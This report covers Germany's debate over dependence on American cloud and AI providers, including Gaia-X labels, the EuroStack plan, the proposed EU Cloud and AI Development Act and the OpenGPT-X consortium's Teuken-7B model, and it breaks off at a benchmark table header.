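# Germany's AI sovereignty debate: Gaia-X, OpenGPT-X and sovereign cloud deals

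## Why does Germany worry about depending on American cloud and AI companies?

Germany's AI sovereignty debate is about how far the German state and German firms should rely on American companies for computing and artificial intelligence. Since 2019 Germany has tried to reduce this reliance in several ways, including Gaia-X, a set of shared rules for European clouds; Teuken-7B, a language model that a consortium built with public money; and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the software company SAP that runs Microsoft software in Germany for public authorities. The worry about dependence began with cloud computing, before the current wave of AI.

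Cloud customers rent processing power, storage and ready-made software in data centres that someone else runs, instead of buying their own servers. They pay by use or by subscription. Companies that provide these services worldwide are called hyperscalers, which in this report means Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AI has made them more important because the largest models need more specialised chips than most customers could buy, so most people use models through a cloud provider.

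The three American hyperscalers held 70 percent of the European cloud market in mid-2025, and all European providers together held 15 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, are both German and had 2 percent each. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Their share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there since. In November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) still described the three American companies as largely dominant in Europe, even as more buyers turned to local suppliers.

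The federal government is a large customer too. *Microsoft Dependency*, by the IT-security lawyer Kipker, reports that it spent €481.4 million on Microsoft licences in 2025, up from €347.7 million in 2024 and €274.1 million in 2023. An older count, which Left Party MPs quoted in a question to the government, gives only €204.5 million for 2024, up 3 percent on the year before, so the two series evidently measure different things. The government's answer, *Lizenzkosten der Bundesverwaltung für Produkte von Microsoft und anderen US-amerikanischen Techkonzernen* (2026), lists each ministry's 2025 spending on software licences from all suppliers. This adds up to about €629 million, without the intelligence services and most of the Chancellery.

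### Sovereignty, layer by layer

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, firm or person to choose, control and replace the digital technology they rely on. AI sovereignty is the same ability applied to chips, data centres, models, data and services. The federal government works with a similar idea. Its *Digitale Souveränität und Nutzung von Open Source bei Clouds der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) names three aims for public IT: the ability to switch supplier at reasonable cost, the skills to understand and shape the technology, and enough influence on suppliers to get requirements met. When asked to rate different types of cloud against these aims, the government declined, saying that it can judge only a concrete case and that any type of cloud could in principle meet any criterion.

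A "sovereign cloud" is a cloud service that its seller presents as being under local control. The degree of control varies between offers, so it helps to examine each layer of an offer separately.

| Layer | What to ask | What a foreign answer exposes the customer to |
|---|---|---|
| Location of data | In which country do the servers stand? | Local seizure, local courts |
| Ownership of hardware | Who owns the data centre and the machines? | The owner can sell, close or repurpose them |
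| Operating staff | Who has administrator access, and who employs them? | Staff can read data or follow a foreign order |
| Software and updates | Who writes the code and delivers the patches? | Security decays once updates stop |
| AI model | Who holds the model's trained parameters, and can the customer run a copy? | The supplier can change or withdraw the model |
| Chips | Who designs and makes the processors? | Export limits block expansion and replacement |
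| Law | Which states can give the supplier orders? | Compelled disclosure, sanctions |

A data centre in Frankfurt resolves only the issue in the first row. The issue in the last row affects the others, because a state that can give orders to the software maker or the model's owner may not need access to the data centre.

### Can American authorities read the data?

Two American laws drive this concern. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever it is stored, when investigators in a criminal case present a valid warrant, subpoena or court order. This includes data held by a German subsidiary if the American parent company can access it. A European company that does enough business in America can also fall under US jurisdiction, so European ownership reduces the exposure but does not always end it. Section 702 of the Foreign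 Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies compel American communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme and its rules, but not each target. The EU's highest court struck down an EU-US agreement on data transfers in 2020, in large part because of section 702. The European Commission approved a successor in 2023.

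The best-known evidence comes from France, where Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. Senators asked him to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

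US authorities have the legal power to order American providers to hand over data, and Microsoft's lawyer would not deny it. There is little record of its use against European public bodies, and providers do contest orders in court. European states also claim similar powers. Since August 2026, EU rules have let a prosecutor in one member state order data directly from a provider in another, wherever the data are stored. But outsiders can hardly check the claim that the US power has not been used against European public bodies, because US orders can require secrecy.

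Encryption is the usual technical safeguard. If a customer encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the keys on its own machines, a provider under a US order can hand over only the encrypted files and any records of who stored what and when. Many offers provide weaker protection because the customer creates the key but then deposits it with the provider, who can use it to decrypt the files.

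Holding its own encryption keys protects a customer's data only while the data is stored. A language model works on the unencrypted prompt, so the text is readable in the server's memory during processing, whoever holds the key to the stored copy. "Confidential computing" reduces this exposure by keeping the memory encrypted and decrypting it only inside the processor, where the operator's staff cannot see it. The customer then has to trust whoever designed the chip, usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia, and whoever wrote the software running on it. Methods of calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for everyday use with large models. An authority that wants an American-run AI service to summarise its files therefore has to rely on contracts, staff rules and hardware it did not make, even if it holds its own keys.

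### Can Washington switch it off?

US sanctions forbid American companies to serve people on a sanctions list, and companies that do so face heavy penalties. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology. Either may force a supplier to cut off a customer it would rather keep.

Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, came under US sanctions in February 2025, and in May news broke that he had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Left Party MPs said in a question to the German government that Microsoft had blocked it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company never stopped serving the court and was in contact with it throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection. Both sides agree that a sanctioned person in Europe lost an American service, but they dispute who made the decision. The story has also been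 exaggerated in retelling. In IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic of T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT arm and a seller of alternatives, says the court itself lost access to Microsoft services. Microsoft later promised not to block accounts in such cases again, but the MPs think it could revise that promise at any time.

A bigger case followed in AI on 12 June 2026, when the American company Anthropic disabled its new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, days after releasing them. A US export control directive had required it to suspend access by foreign nationals (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to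 Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The German digital industry association Bitkom warned that the block showed how much Germany and Europe depend on the United States for powerful models (*US-Sperre für KI-Software löst Sorgen in Digitalbranche aus*, 2026). Frischholz called it a kill switch for AI in *3 Erkenntnisse*. The US government then lifted the controls, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models*).

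The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the stated reason was security, not pressure on Europe. Von Lindern (2026), in *Donald Trump zeigt, dass er am längsten KI-Hebel sitzt*, conceded that the order might be exaggerated but called it an alarm signal for Europe. That seems about right, because a sudden cut-off of a leading model had been only a scenario in position papers before June 2026. The interruption set a precedent and affected paying customers who had done nothing wrong, regardless of where their data were stored. A model with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would have kept running on the customer's own machines.

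The federal government has a partial defence for its office computers. When asked what it would do if Microsoft blocked officials' Windows accounts, it said this could not happen on the Bundesclient, its standard workplace system, because the system does not rely on cloud services such as Azure. But it aims to supply the Bundesclient to 240,000 workplaces only by 2032, and the digital ministry said it did not know how individual ministries had built their existing systems. The government's answer also covered only blocked accounts, not the loss of security updates, without which its computers would not stay safe for long.

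### Lock-in and price

Lock-in is the cost and difficulty of leaving a supplier once systems and staff have adapted to it. Kipker attributes German offices' dependence on Microsoft more to the bundle than to any one product. Windows, Office, email, user identities, security tools and cloud infrastructure all connect to one another, so an authority that replaces one has to rebuild its links to the rest. It may therefore reject a suitable alternative because switching costs too much. Subscriptions increase the dependence, since a subscriber who stops paying loses the software, while the owner of a permanent licence keeps it. According to heise's *Digital sovereignty*, federal spending on permanent Microsoft licences fell from €98.5 million in 2023 to about €80 million in 2024, while subscription fees rose from €29 million to over €40 million.

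The expected cost of Microsoft's July 2026 price rise gives some idea of German public bodies' bargaining position. The defence ministry, which has about 250,000 Microsoft workplaces, told the federal government to expect a 27 percent increase and had set aside no money for it. One food-safety institute expected 41.7 percent. Others expected 8 to 10 percent, or no increase where contracts were still running. A good contract therefore protects a customer until it ends. The EU's Data Act should also help, because it obliges cloud providers to make switching easier and bans switching fees from January 2027. Customers who switch would still have to retrain staff and rewrite specialist software.

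Switching away from Microsoft has taken a lot of work in Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state. The state has been replacing Microsoft Office with the free office suite LibreOffice, and in October 2025 it finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's mail system to open-source software. That December, its digital ministry said the state would save over €15 million on licences in 2026 and have one-off expenses of €9 million that year. The ministry also said almost 80 percent of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, while the rest still depended on specialist programs tied to Microsoft.

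Staff, including those in the courts, complained about email problems during the changeover, and the responsible minister, Dirk Schrödter, admitted mistakes. The opposition Social Democrats said that far fewer than 80 percent of employees could work properly with the new tools. The ministry, which backed the switch, calculates that it will pay for itself within a year, but its figures leave out the working hours that staff lost. Few others have gone as far. Bavaria had planned to spend a billion euros on an American subscription model, according to *Datensouveränität ein Sieg der Vernunft in Bayern*, an attack on the plan by the campaign group Humanistische Union.

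### Where the money and the skills go

The last worry is economic. Licence fees and cloud rents fund the leading providers' next data centres and engineers, which further improve their products. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, calls the cloud "a game of scale" and sees no European company investing as much as is needed. American providers invest about €10 billion a quarter in Europe alone. Kipker adds that public buyers help fund this investment with tax money. An administration that runs only one supplier's products also gradually loses people who could evaluate or build an alternative.

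Dinsdale's figure can also support the other side. Those €10 billion go into European sites, bringing construction work, taxes and technicians' jobs, and a German manufacturer that rents cheap, good computing may gain more than a German cloud company loses. Economically, this is the weakest of the four worries. It becomes more serious when combined with the threat of a cut-off, because a country that has let its own suppliers decline has nothing to switch to.

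### The case for buying American

Defenders of the big American cloud companies argue that they can afford security teams, spare data centres on several continents and a range of services that no German competitor matches. Their best example is Ukraine, which changed its rules in early 2022 so that government data could move to foreign clouds. Much of that data survived Russian attacks on servers in Ukraine because Amazon and Microsoft held copies abroad. But size does not guarantee security. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud, and a US government review board called the intrusion preventable.

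Waiting for European alternatives also has drawbacks. *Rechtssicherer Einsatz von Hyperscaler-KI im öffentlichen Sektor* (2026), a guest article in Behörden Spiegel about a case study by the consultancy PwC on using hyperscalers' AI lawfully, argues that AI can improve administrative processes, relieve staff and soften a shortage of skilled workers. If an authority holds out for a European product of equal quality, it and its applicants may wait for years. Sovereignty plans tend to leave out this loss because it appears in no budget.

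German cloud providers also depend on American suppliers. They use processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and often run American software. The federal government's own dependence extends well beyond Microsoft. Its listed contracts include three defence framework agreements for Cisco network equipment and services, with ceilings of €280 million, €185 million and €124 million over seven years. Even the BSI, the federal office that sets security requirements for government clouds, paid Amazon for the infrastructure of its web portal.

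Germany would lose some American technology faster than others if Washington cut off access. Chips already installed in German data centres would keep working, and their owners would have years to replace them. Software without updates would last for months, but a rented model could be gone the same day. Spending on sovereignty therefore makes most sense for models and services, before chips. Sceptics say that "sovereign" is only a more expensive label if every option is partly American, but this goes too far because it ignores how quickly each technology could be lost.

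### Do buyers ask where a model comes from?

Public buyers have started to act on these worries. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded sovereign-cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups, including Germany's StackIT, which also signed a framework agreement with the Dutch government. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which summarises the same Reuters report, also lists recent tenders with sovereignty requirements from German public broadcasters, Swiss federal bodies and the Danish state railway. According to Google Cloud, cited by IT之家, public tenders now cover independent operation, control of encryption keys and ways out of the contract, as well as the country where data is stored. The sums are still small. The Commission's award comes to at most €30 million a year, a sixteenth of what the German federal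 administration alone paid for Microsoft licences in 2025. In July 2026 Computer Weekly's *Europe’s sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026) reported from a Munich industry meeting that purchasing, more than technology, was the main test of those ambitions.

There is less evidence about AI models specifically, and it comes from a company that sells access to them. SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, told Reuters in October 2026 that clients now weigh a model's origin alongside price and performance, and regularly ask whether their data could end up in the wrong place (EconoTimes, *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*). Asam said SAP had recently signed agreements with government bodies and defence contractors, and wanted to offer models from Europe and Canada. SAP has an interest in this trend, since it already markets a choice of more than 70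 models as protection against relying on one provider. Asam described preferences that vary by customer and use, rather than a general move away from American models. Some customers in the United States, for instance, might rule out Chinese models. A large defence ministry would judge the question differently from a small business, and an open-weight model from any country could be suitable for some back-office work, including SAP's own.

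## Why did Gaia-X not produce a European cloud, and would EuroStack do better?

Gaia-X was Germany's first large attempt to reduce this dependence. Economics minister Peter Altmaier presented it at a government summit in Dortmund in October 2019. France joined in June 2020, and eleven German and eleven French organisations then founded an association in Brussels to run it. In September 2020, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised the European Parliament a European cloud based on Gaia-X.

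Gaia-X did not produce a European cloud because its design did not include one. The German concept was a "federated" infrastructure in which existing providers would keep their own machines and customers but follow common rules, so that customers could compare, combine and switch between their services. The Gaia-X association writes the rules and the software that checks compliance with them, but it owns no data centres and rents out no storage.

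When critics call Gaia-X a failure, the association replies that it never set out to build an EU cloud. It said so in a statement that the Dutch software developer Bert Hubert published below a hostile post on berthub.eu, *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*. But the statement also quotes the association's 2021 mission, which includes an "EU-anchored federation of cloud infrastructure and data services". Customers still cannot use the members' clouds as if they were one, so Gaia-X has fallen short of its own aim as well as von der Leyen's.

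### How a service gets a label

What Gaia-X does offer is a way to check claims about a service. Suppose a storage company in Leipzig wants a label. Under the current rules, which Gaia-X (2026) issued in July, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company proves its identity with an electronic certificate from an issuer that Gaia-X trusts, for instance one recognised under the EU's rules on electronic signatures.
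2. It describes its service in a machine-readable file that uses Gaia-X's vocabulary. The file lists, among other things, where the data centres are, which methods customers can use to export their files, and how long they have to do so after the contract ends.
3. It signs these claims as verifiable credentials. These are digital statements whose signature lets anyone check who made them and whether someone has altered them since.
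4. For the two higher labels, an outside auditor has to confirm the claims. Existing certificates count, such as those under the BSI's C5 catalogue for cloud security or its French counterpart SecNumCloud, so the company need not pay for the same audit twice.
5. A clearing house, an online checking service that companies such as T-Systems operate for Gaia-X, tests the file's format and compares the signatures with a registry of trusted issuers. It then returns a signed credential confirming the label.

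A buyer can search for all storage services with a given label and see who vouched for each claim, which saves a purchasing office from reading fifty brochures. But a clearing house can only confirm that the Leipzig company signed its statement about exporting files. It does not test whether the export works. Two storage services with the same label can also work differently, so a customer who moves from one to the other may still have to rewrite software.

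### What each label demands

Gaia-X has a basic level, called Standard Compliance, and three labels above it. The table combines the 2026 rules with the plainer descriptions in Gaia-X's *Compliance Document Marketing Summary 2024* (2024). The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

| Level | Who vouches for the security claims | Where the data is | Protection from non-European law |
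|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Compliance | The provider | Anywhere, if disclosed | None |
| Label Level 1 | The provider | Anywhere EU data protection law allows | Only what EU data protection law gives |
| Label Level 2 | An outside auditor | In the EEA only, if the customer wants | No bar on a foreign parent company |
| Label Level 3 | An outside auditor | In the EEA only | Provider has its headquarters in Europe; no access from outside the EEA |

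Only Level 3 deals with the CLOUD Act. An American hyperscaler could obtain Level 2 for a Frankfurt service while its parent company remained subject to US orders. Earlier editions of the Level 3 criteria also barred non-European shareholders from controlling the provider and required it to keep non-European subcontractors away from customers' data.

Even Level 3 does not make a provider immune from foreign courts. The label shows that a provider is European, but not which foreign courts can order it to hand over data. In September 2025 a Canadian court upheld an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud, which also operates in Canada, to give police customer data from servers in France and elsewhere. OVHcloud contested the order. Two months later Gaia-X named OVHcloud among the first five holders of the Level 3 label, in an announcement carried by Daily Squib's *Gaia-X enters season two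 of data spaces and digital ecosystems*.

The other four were Cloud Temple and Thésée DataCenter from France, and Opiquad and Seeweb from Italy. No German provider held Gaia-X's highest label six years after a German minister launched the project.

### Why did the hyperscalers get in?

Gaia-X opened its membership to companies from any country. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and the American data-analysis company Palantir joined around the start of 2021. Only companies with European headquarters could sit on the board, but the others could join the committees that drafted the technical rules.

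Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, was the first to leave, announcing its departure in November 2021 during Gaia-X's summit in Milan. Hubert quotes its complaint that the big foreign providers had flooded the technical committees with proposals and comments until the Europeans could not keep up. This is plausible even if nobody intended sabotage, because a hyperscaler can pay several people just to attend standards meetings, which a mid-sized cloud company usually can't do.

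In a guest commentary, *Gaia-X Lives*, Ulrich Ahle, Gaia-X's chief executive until autumn 2026, defended its policy of excluding nobody. He argued that everyone who takes part must follow European data protection law, be transparent about processing and guarantee that customers can leave. His argument is reasonable for labels, since a catalogue of cloud services would be odd without the hyperscalers. It is weaker for the committees, because Scaleway objected to competitors helping to write the rules, and a promise to obey those rules does not address that objection.

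The committees were also slow. Hubert found that many key Gaia-X documents did not exist yet and that others had not changed since 2021. By early 2025, one early member had gone into liquidation: Agdatahub, a French company that had raised €4.8 million to build a platform for sharing farm data.

### Three critics

Hubert's objection is mainly technical. A usable cloud standard would specify how to store a file, start a virtual machine or query a database, so that the same software could run at any provider. Gaia-X's documents contain none of this. They provide a way to exchange verified statements about standards, which Hubert considers two steps away from anything useful. He would rather combine the software skills of small European providers such as Exoscale and Upcloud with the cheap, plentiful servers of Hetzner, OVHcloud or Ionos, and have the project run on its own services from the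 start.

Hubert also thinks Gaia-X does harm, because politicians believe Europe is already building a rival to Amazon and so overlook better projects. He has often had to correct this belief in person, but he names no project that lost funding because of it. He puts German spending at perhaps more than €200 million, though he says he has only heard this.

Stefane Fermigier, a French open-source advocate, makes the harshest criticism of the members in *Gaia-X* (Fermigier, 2025), published on a EuroStack website. He describes the hyperscalers as a possible Trojan horse and treats Agdatahub's end as a symptom of the whole project's failure. One bankrupt start-up is weak evidence for that, since Gaia-X never promised its members customers. Fermigier also repeats a claim by Francesco Bonfiglio, Ahle's predecessor, that European providers lost three quarters of their market share in three years,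 but the Synergy figures show a smaller and slower decline. Fermigier's remedy, that public buyers should choose open-source software by default, deserves to be judged separately from these arguments.

Baur (2026) is less dismissive in *European ambitions captured by American clouds*. He sees a paradox in Gaia-X contesting the dominance of foreign providers while admitting them as members. In his account, Gaia-X changed in response to the infrastructure those companies already owned, and political and commercial actors came to share its governance in a hybrid form. He argues that it still pursues sovereignty, but in a broad sense, by building compliance with rules into the technology. On this reading, Gaia-X became something like a regulator but had no power to enforce compliance.

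### What did the money buy?

Defenders of Gaia-X point to data spaces, in which organisations exchange data under common rules while each keeps its own data. Ahle counts more than 180 "use cases" across Europe that apply the Gaia-X framework. The figure covers projects of every size and maturity and does not measure how much data passes through them.

Germany's economics ministry paid about €132 million for eleven projects in fields including vehicle repair, construction, health and shipping. One was OpenGPT-X, the consortium behind Teuken-7B. In the winter of 2024–25 the ministry said all eleven had finished with practical results and had high potential for use, according to Heise's *Ministry*. But the ministry was assessing its own programme, and potential is a modest claim after three years of funding. Its digital commissioner, Anna Christmann, said the next task was to get the applications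 into wide use.

Catena-X, a data space for the car industry, is the best evidence in defence of Gaia-X. A carmaker that must calculate the carbon footprint of a seat needs figures from the seat's maker, which needs them from its steel and foam suppliers, several tiers down. None of these companies wants to put its production data in a database that customers and rivals can read. In Catena-X, each company keeps its data on a system it chooses and runs connector software that releases specific figures to specific partners on agreed terms. The same links can help trace a faulty part.

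BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen all back Catena-X, and a company they co-founded has run the network commercially since 2023. That is more than most publicly funded data projects achieve. It is harder to establish how many suppliers exchange data through it every day. Ahle and the association's reply to Hubert both cite Catena-X as proof of success, but neither gives a number. Suppliers can also run their connectors on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, so even if Catena-X thrived, it would not reduce the dependence on hyperscalers.

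Public money is now running out. In an October interview, El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X): "Los espacios de datos tienen que sobrevivir* (2026), Ahle said that financing pilot projects was no longer enough and that data spaces must survive without subsidies. By 19 November Gaia-X had a new chief executive and a narrower plan. Connecting data spaces with one another was the more modest goal left after the federated cloud faded, but El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reports that Gaia-X has pushed it back and will spend 2027 putting existing technology into production and applying it to AI agents.

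Much of this follows from Gaia-X's original design, which let suppliers certify their services but did not require buyers to ask for certification. A European provider could spend money on Level 3 certification and win no additional orders, while public authorities kept renewing their contracts with American providers.

### EuroStack: build it and buy it

Under the EuroStack plan, public authorities would give preference to European digital products, so that the companies building them had customers. The Italian economist Francesca Bria, with Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone, set out the plan in a February 2025 report published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The report divides digital technology into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud, software, and data with AI. Europe would invest in all of them, because a European cloud that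 runs American software on American chips would still depend on American suppliers. The report puts the cost at about €300 billion by 2035 and proposes a technology fund that would start with €10 billion.

In March 2025, close to a hundred companies and associations, including Airbus, Dassault Systèmes, OVHcloud, Nextcloud and Proton, took up the last point in a letter to von der Leyen. They asked for a formal "buy European" requirement in public procurement, from which several of them would profit, and for a fund to support infrastructure. They accepted that European products would contain foreign parts. They argued that private investors would pay for much of the infrastructure once they could see reliable demand.

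The best-known counter-estimate, more than €5 trillion, comes from the Chamber of Progress, an American trade group whose corporate funders have included Amazon, Apple and Google. It is about seventeen times Bria's figure, and the two almost certainly describe different projects. The higher estimate appears to cover rebuilding Europe's whole American-led technology supply, whereas the EuroStack report proposes credible alternatives at each layer and continued trade. Both sides had an interest in the result, and neither estimate resembles a budget that a finance ministry could approve.

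The lower figure of €300 billion, spread over ten years, is €30 billion a year for seven layers, which is less than American providers already invest in European cloud infrastructure alone. EuroStack would therefore not match them product for product, and its success would depend on whether guaranteed state orders can sustain suppliers that are smaller and, at first, often worse. Public buyers would face higher prices or missing functions, which the headline cost does not include.

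EuroStack offers a better reason than Gaia-X to choose a European provider. Its purchasing rule would bring providers revenue to pay for engineers. But EuroStack needs legislation and government money, while Gaia-X could begin without much of either.

### How much has become EU law?

No part of EuroStack's purchasing rule for cloud and AI was in force by December 2026, but a weaker version was under consideration. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, Level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, and Level 2 requires demonstrated independence from non-EU countries. Level 3 adds European ownership, control and staff, and Level 4 adds control over the full supply chain. Providers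 would assess themselves for Level 1 and pay independent auditors for the other levels.

This resembles the Gaia-X labels, except that public bodies would have to apply the levels when buying services. Each member state would identify public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as defence, justice, policing and essential services, and decide whether each needs Level 2, 3 or 4. Authorities carrying out those activities could buy only services at one of these levels. If an assessment required them to change provider, they would have at most twelve months to do so. All other public bodies would have to use Level 1.

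The reference to public order has a legal purpose. A World Trade Organization agreement obliges the EU to open many public contracts to American bidders, but allows exceptions to protect public order. A general rule to buy European would be harder to defend. The draft comes closest to such a rule in its article on "Union added value", which requires buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems to give credit for a bidder's contribution to Europe's technology industry. This credit must be "ancillary and not decisive", which is considerably less than the industry letter had asked for.

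Authorities may also depart from the rules if no recognised service meets the need, if a similar tender within the past year drew no suitable bids, or if complying would be disproportionately expensive. In addition, the Commission may admit providers from approved foreign countries to Level 3. Such a country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that European law does not recognise, a condition the United States would not currently meet.

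The draft has a larger gap for AI. It counts remote access to an AI system as a cloud service, but explicitly excludes the system itself and its underlying model from the definition. A European provider hosting an American model could therefore reach a high assurance level based on its hosting. When Anthropic's models were cut off in June 2026, customers could have learned little about their exposure from such a level.

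In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) expect the Act to preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at Level 1, and Level 2 would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with US hyperscalers. The assessment also excludes hardware, although EuroStack's premise is that the layers depend on one another. Irion and Warso want authorities to be free to demand higher levels for ordinary work, and they want open source to be given priority.

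American industry also objects, but on the grounds that the draft is discriminatory. Peters (2026) made this case for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, published the day the draft appeared. Gaia-X welcomed the draft in a statement carried by Daily Squib, *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The European Parliament's research service found the same split more widely in *Cloud and AI development act* (EPRS, 2026), with support from several EU organisations and accusations of discrimination mostly from outside the EU. Both camps are largely arguing for their own sales, so Irion and Warso's criticism is more informative.

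The Act was still a proposal when the research service updated its briefing on 18 November 2026. Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it, and it would not apply until a year after entering into force. If they adopted it in 2027, authorities would have to follow its purchasing rules from 2028, and some could still be moving off their old clouds in 2029.

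## What did OpenGPT-X build, and what is Teuken-7B good for?

OpenGPT-X was the language-model project in the economics ministry's Gaia-X programme. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 on about €14 million of federal money, and two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organisation, led it. TU Dresden's *Multilingual and open source* (2024) lists the other eight partners, including the Jülich research centre, the cloud company IONOS, the AI company Aleph Alpha and the public broadcaster WDR. The consortium released Teuken-7B for anyone to download on 26 November 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared.

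Gaia-X supplied Teuken's funding programme and one route to the model, a looser link than the ministry suggested. In Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Multilingual and Open Source*, state secretary Franziska Brantner called Teuken "a large language model based on Gaia-X" and said that Gaia-X standards guaranteed data processing under the strictest European rules. But a company can also download Teuken from the American platform Hugging Face and run it on Amazon's cloud, where Gaia-X standards provide no such guarantee.

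The training ran on JUWELS, a supercomputer in Jülich. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, report 812,321 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about a month on 1,024 chips, the most they used at once. They thank a separate public body for the computing time, so €14 million probably understates what taxpayers spent.

### Twenty-four languages, in very unequal amounts

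Teuken has about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is small enough to run on one good graphics card. The consortium trained it from scratch in all 24 official EU languages instead of adapting an English model.

About 60 percent of Teuken-7B's training data is not English, compared with 8 percent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks*. The 60 percent seems to include program code, because an earlier version had about 50 percent text in other languages, 40 percent English and some code. English, German, French and Spanish together make up around two thirds of the data, while Maltese accounts for 0.09 percent and Irish for even less. The team gave every language except English extra weight, but 87 percent of the data came from the web, which has little Maltese.

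The consortium first planned to train Teuken-7B on 3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It trained version 0.4, released in November 2024, on 4 trillion tokens and version 0.6, released in 2025, on 6 trillion. Shortly before the 3 trillion mark, it tried switching to a collection of educational web pages, all in English. Scores rose by an average of 3 percent across languages, so good English text can help a model in other languages too.

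### What the tokeniser saves

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, before the model processes it. A tokeniser built mainly from English text keeps common English words whole but may break a German word such as *Krankenversicherung* (health insurance) into four or five tokens. The model has to process every token, and providers usually charge by the token.

A tokeniser's fertility is the average number of tokens it uses per word. A fertility of 1 would mean that every word stays whole, and a higher figure means that words are split into more pieces. Occiglot, a European research group, measured the tokeniser of Mistral, a French AI company, on Wikipedia articles. The table applies Occiglot's figures to a 4,096-token window, the most text that Teuken can handle at once.

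| Language | Tokens per word | Tokens in a 1,000-word text | Words that fit in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 | 1,420 | about 2,880 |
| German | 1.95 | 1,950 | about 2,100 |
| Finnish | 3.35 | 3,350 | about 1,220 |

At the same price per token, the Finnish text would cost more than twice as much as the English one, and less than half as much of it would fit into the window. (Finnish needs fewer words than English to say the same thing, so the real penalty is somewhat smaller.)

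The consortium built Teuken's tokeniser from an equal number of documents in each of the 24 languages. Ali and colleagues found that in 19 of them it used a similar or lower number of tokens per word than rival tokenisers. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, German text takes 22 percent more computing power with Teuken's tokeniser than English text does with Llama 3's. With Mistral's, Hungarian took 148 percent more and Greek 449 percent more. Teuken's figure for German works out at about 1.5 tokens per word, so its context window holds roughly 2,700 German words instead of 2,100.

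A multilingual tokeniser also lowers the cost of training. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023), which Teuken's designers relied on, found that an English-centred tokeniser can add up to 68 percent to the cost of training a multilingual model, and that low fertility (fewer tokens per word) does not reliably predict a better model. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests a drawback to giving languages equal shares when building the tokeniser. It found that giving more weight to languages with little training data produced models that predicted those languages worse.

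Ali and colleagues recommend low fertility, meaning fewer tokens per word, for long legal and medical documents, but a larger context window helps far more with these. Llama 3.1 8B has a 128,000-token window and can take in over twenty times as much German as Teuken, even if it splits words less efficiently. Other developers have also caught up on tokenisation. In Ovcharov's *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (2026), six tokenisers averaged 1.76 tokens per word in German and 2.99 in Finnish. The lowest German figure was 1.55, close to Teuken's.

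### Ahead by 0.7 points

Most tests of language models existed only in English, so OpenGPT-X researchers used DeepL to translate five of them into 20 other languages, as *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) describes. ARC consists of science questions, HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, MMLU covers knowledge in more than 50 subjects, and GSM8K consists of simple maths problems. The researchers began publishing the results on a website, the European LLM Leaderboard, in July 2024. They left out Irish, Maltese and Croatian because the machine translations were too poor, so three of Teuken's 24 languages have no scores.

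These are the percentages of correct answers across 21 languages, from 2024 and 2025. Salamandra comes from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

| Model | Average of the four tests | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
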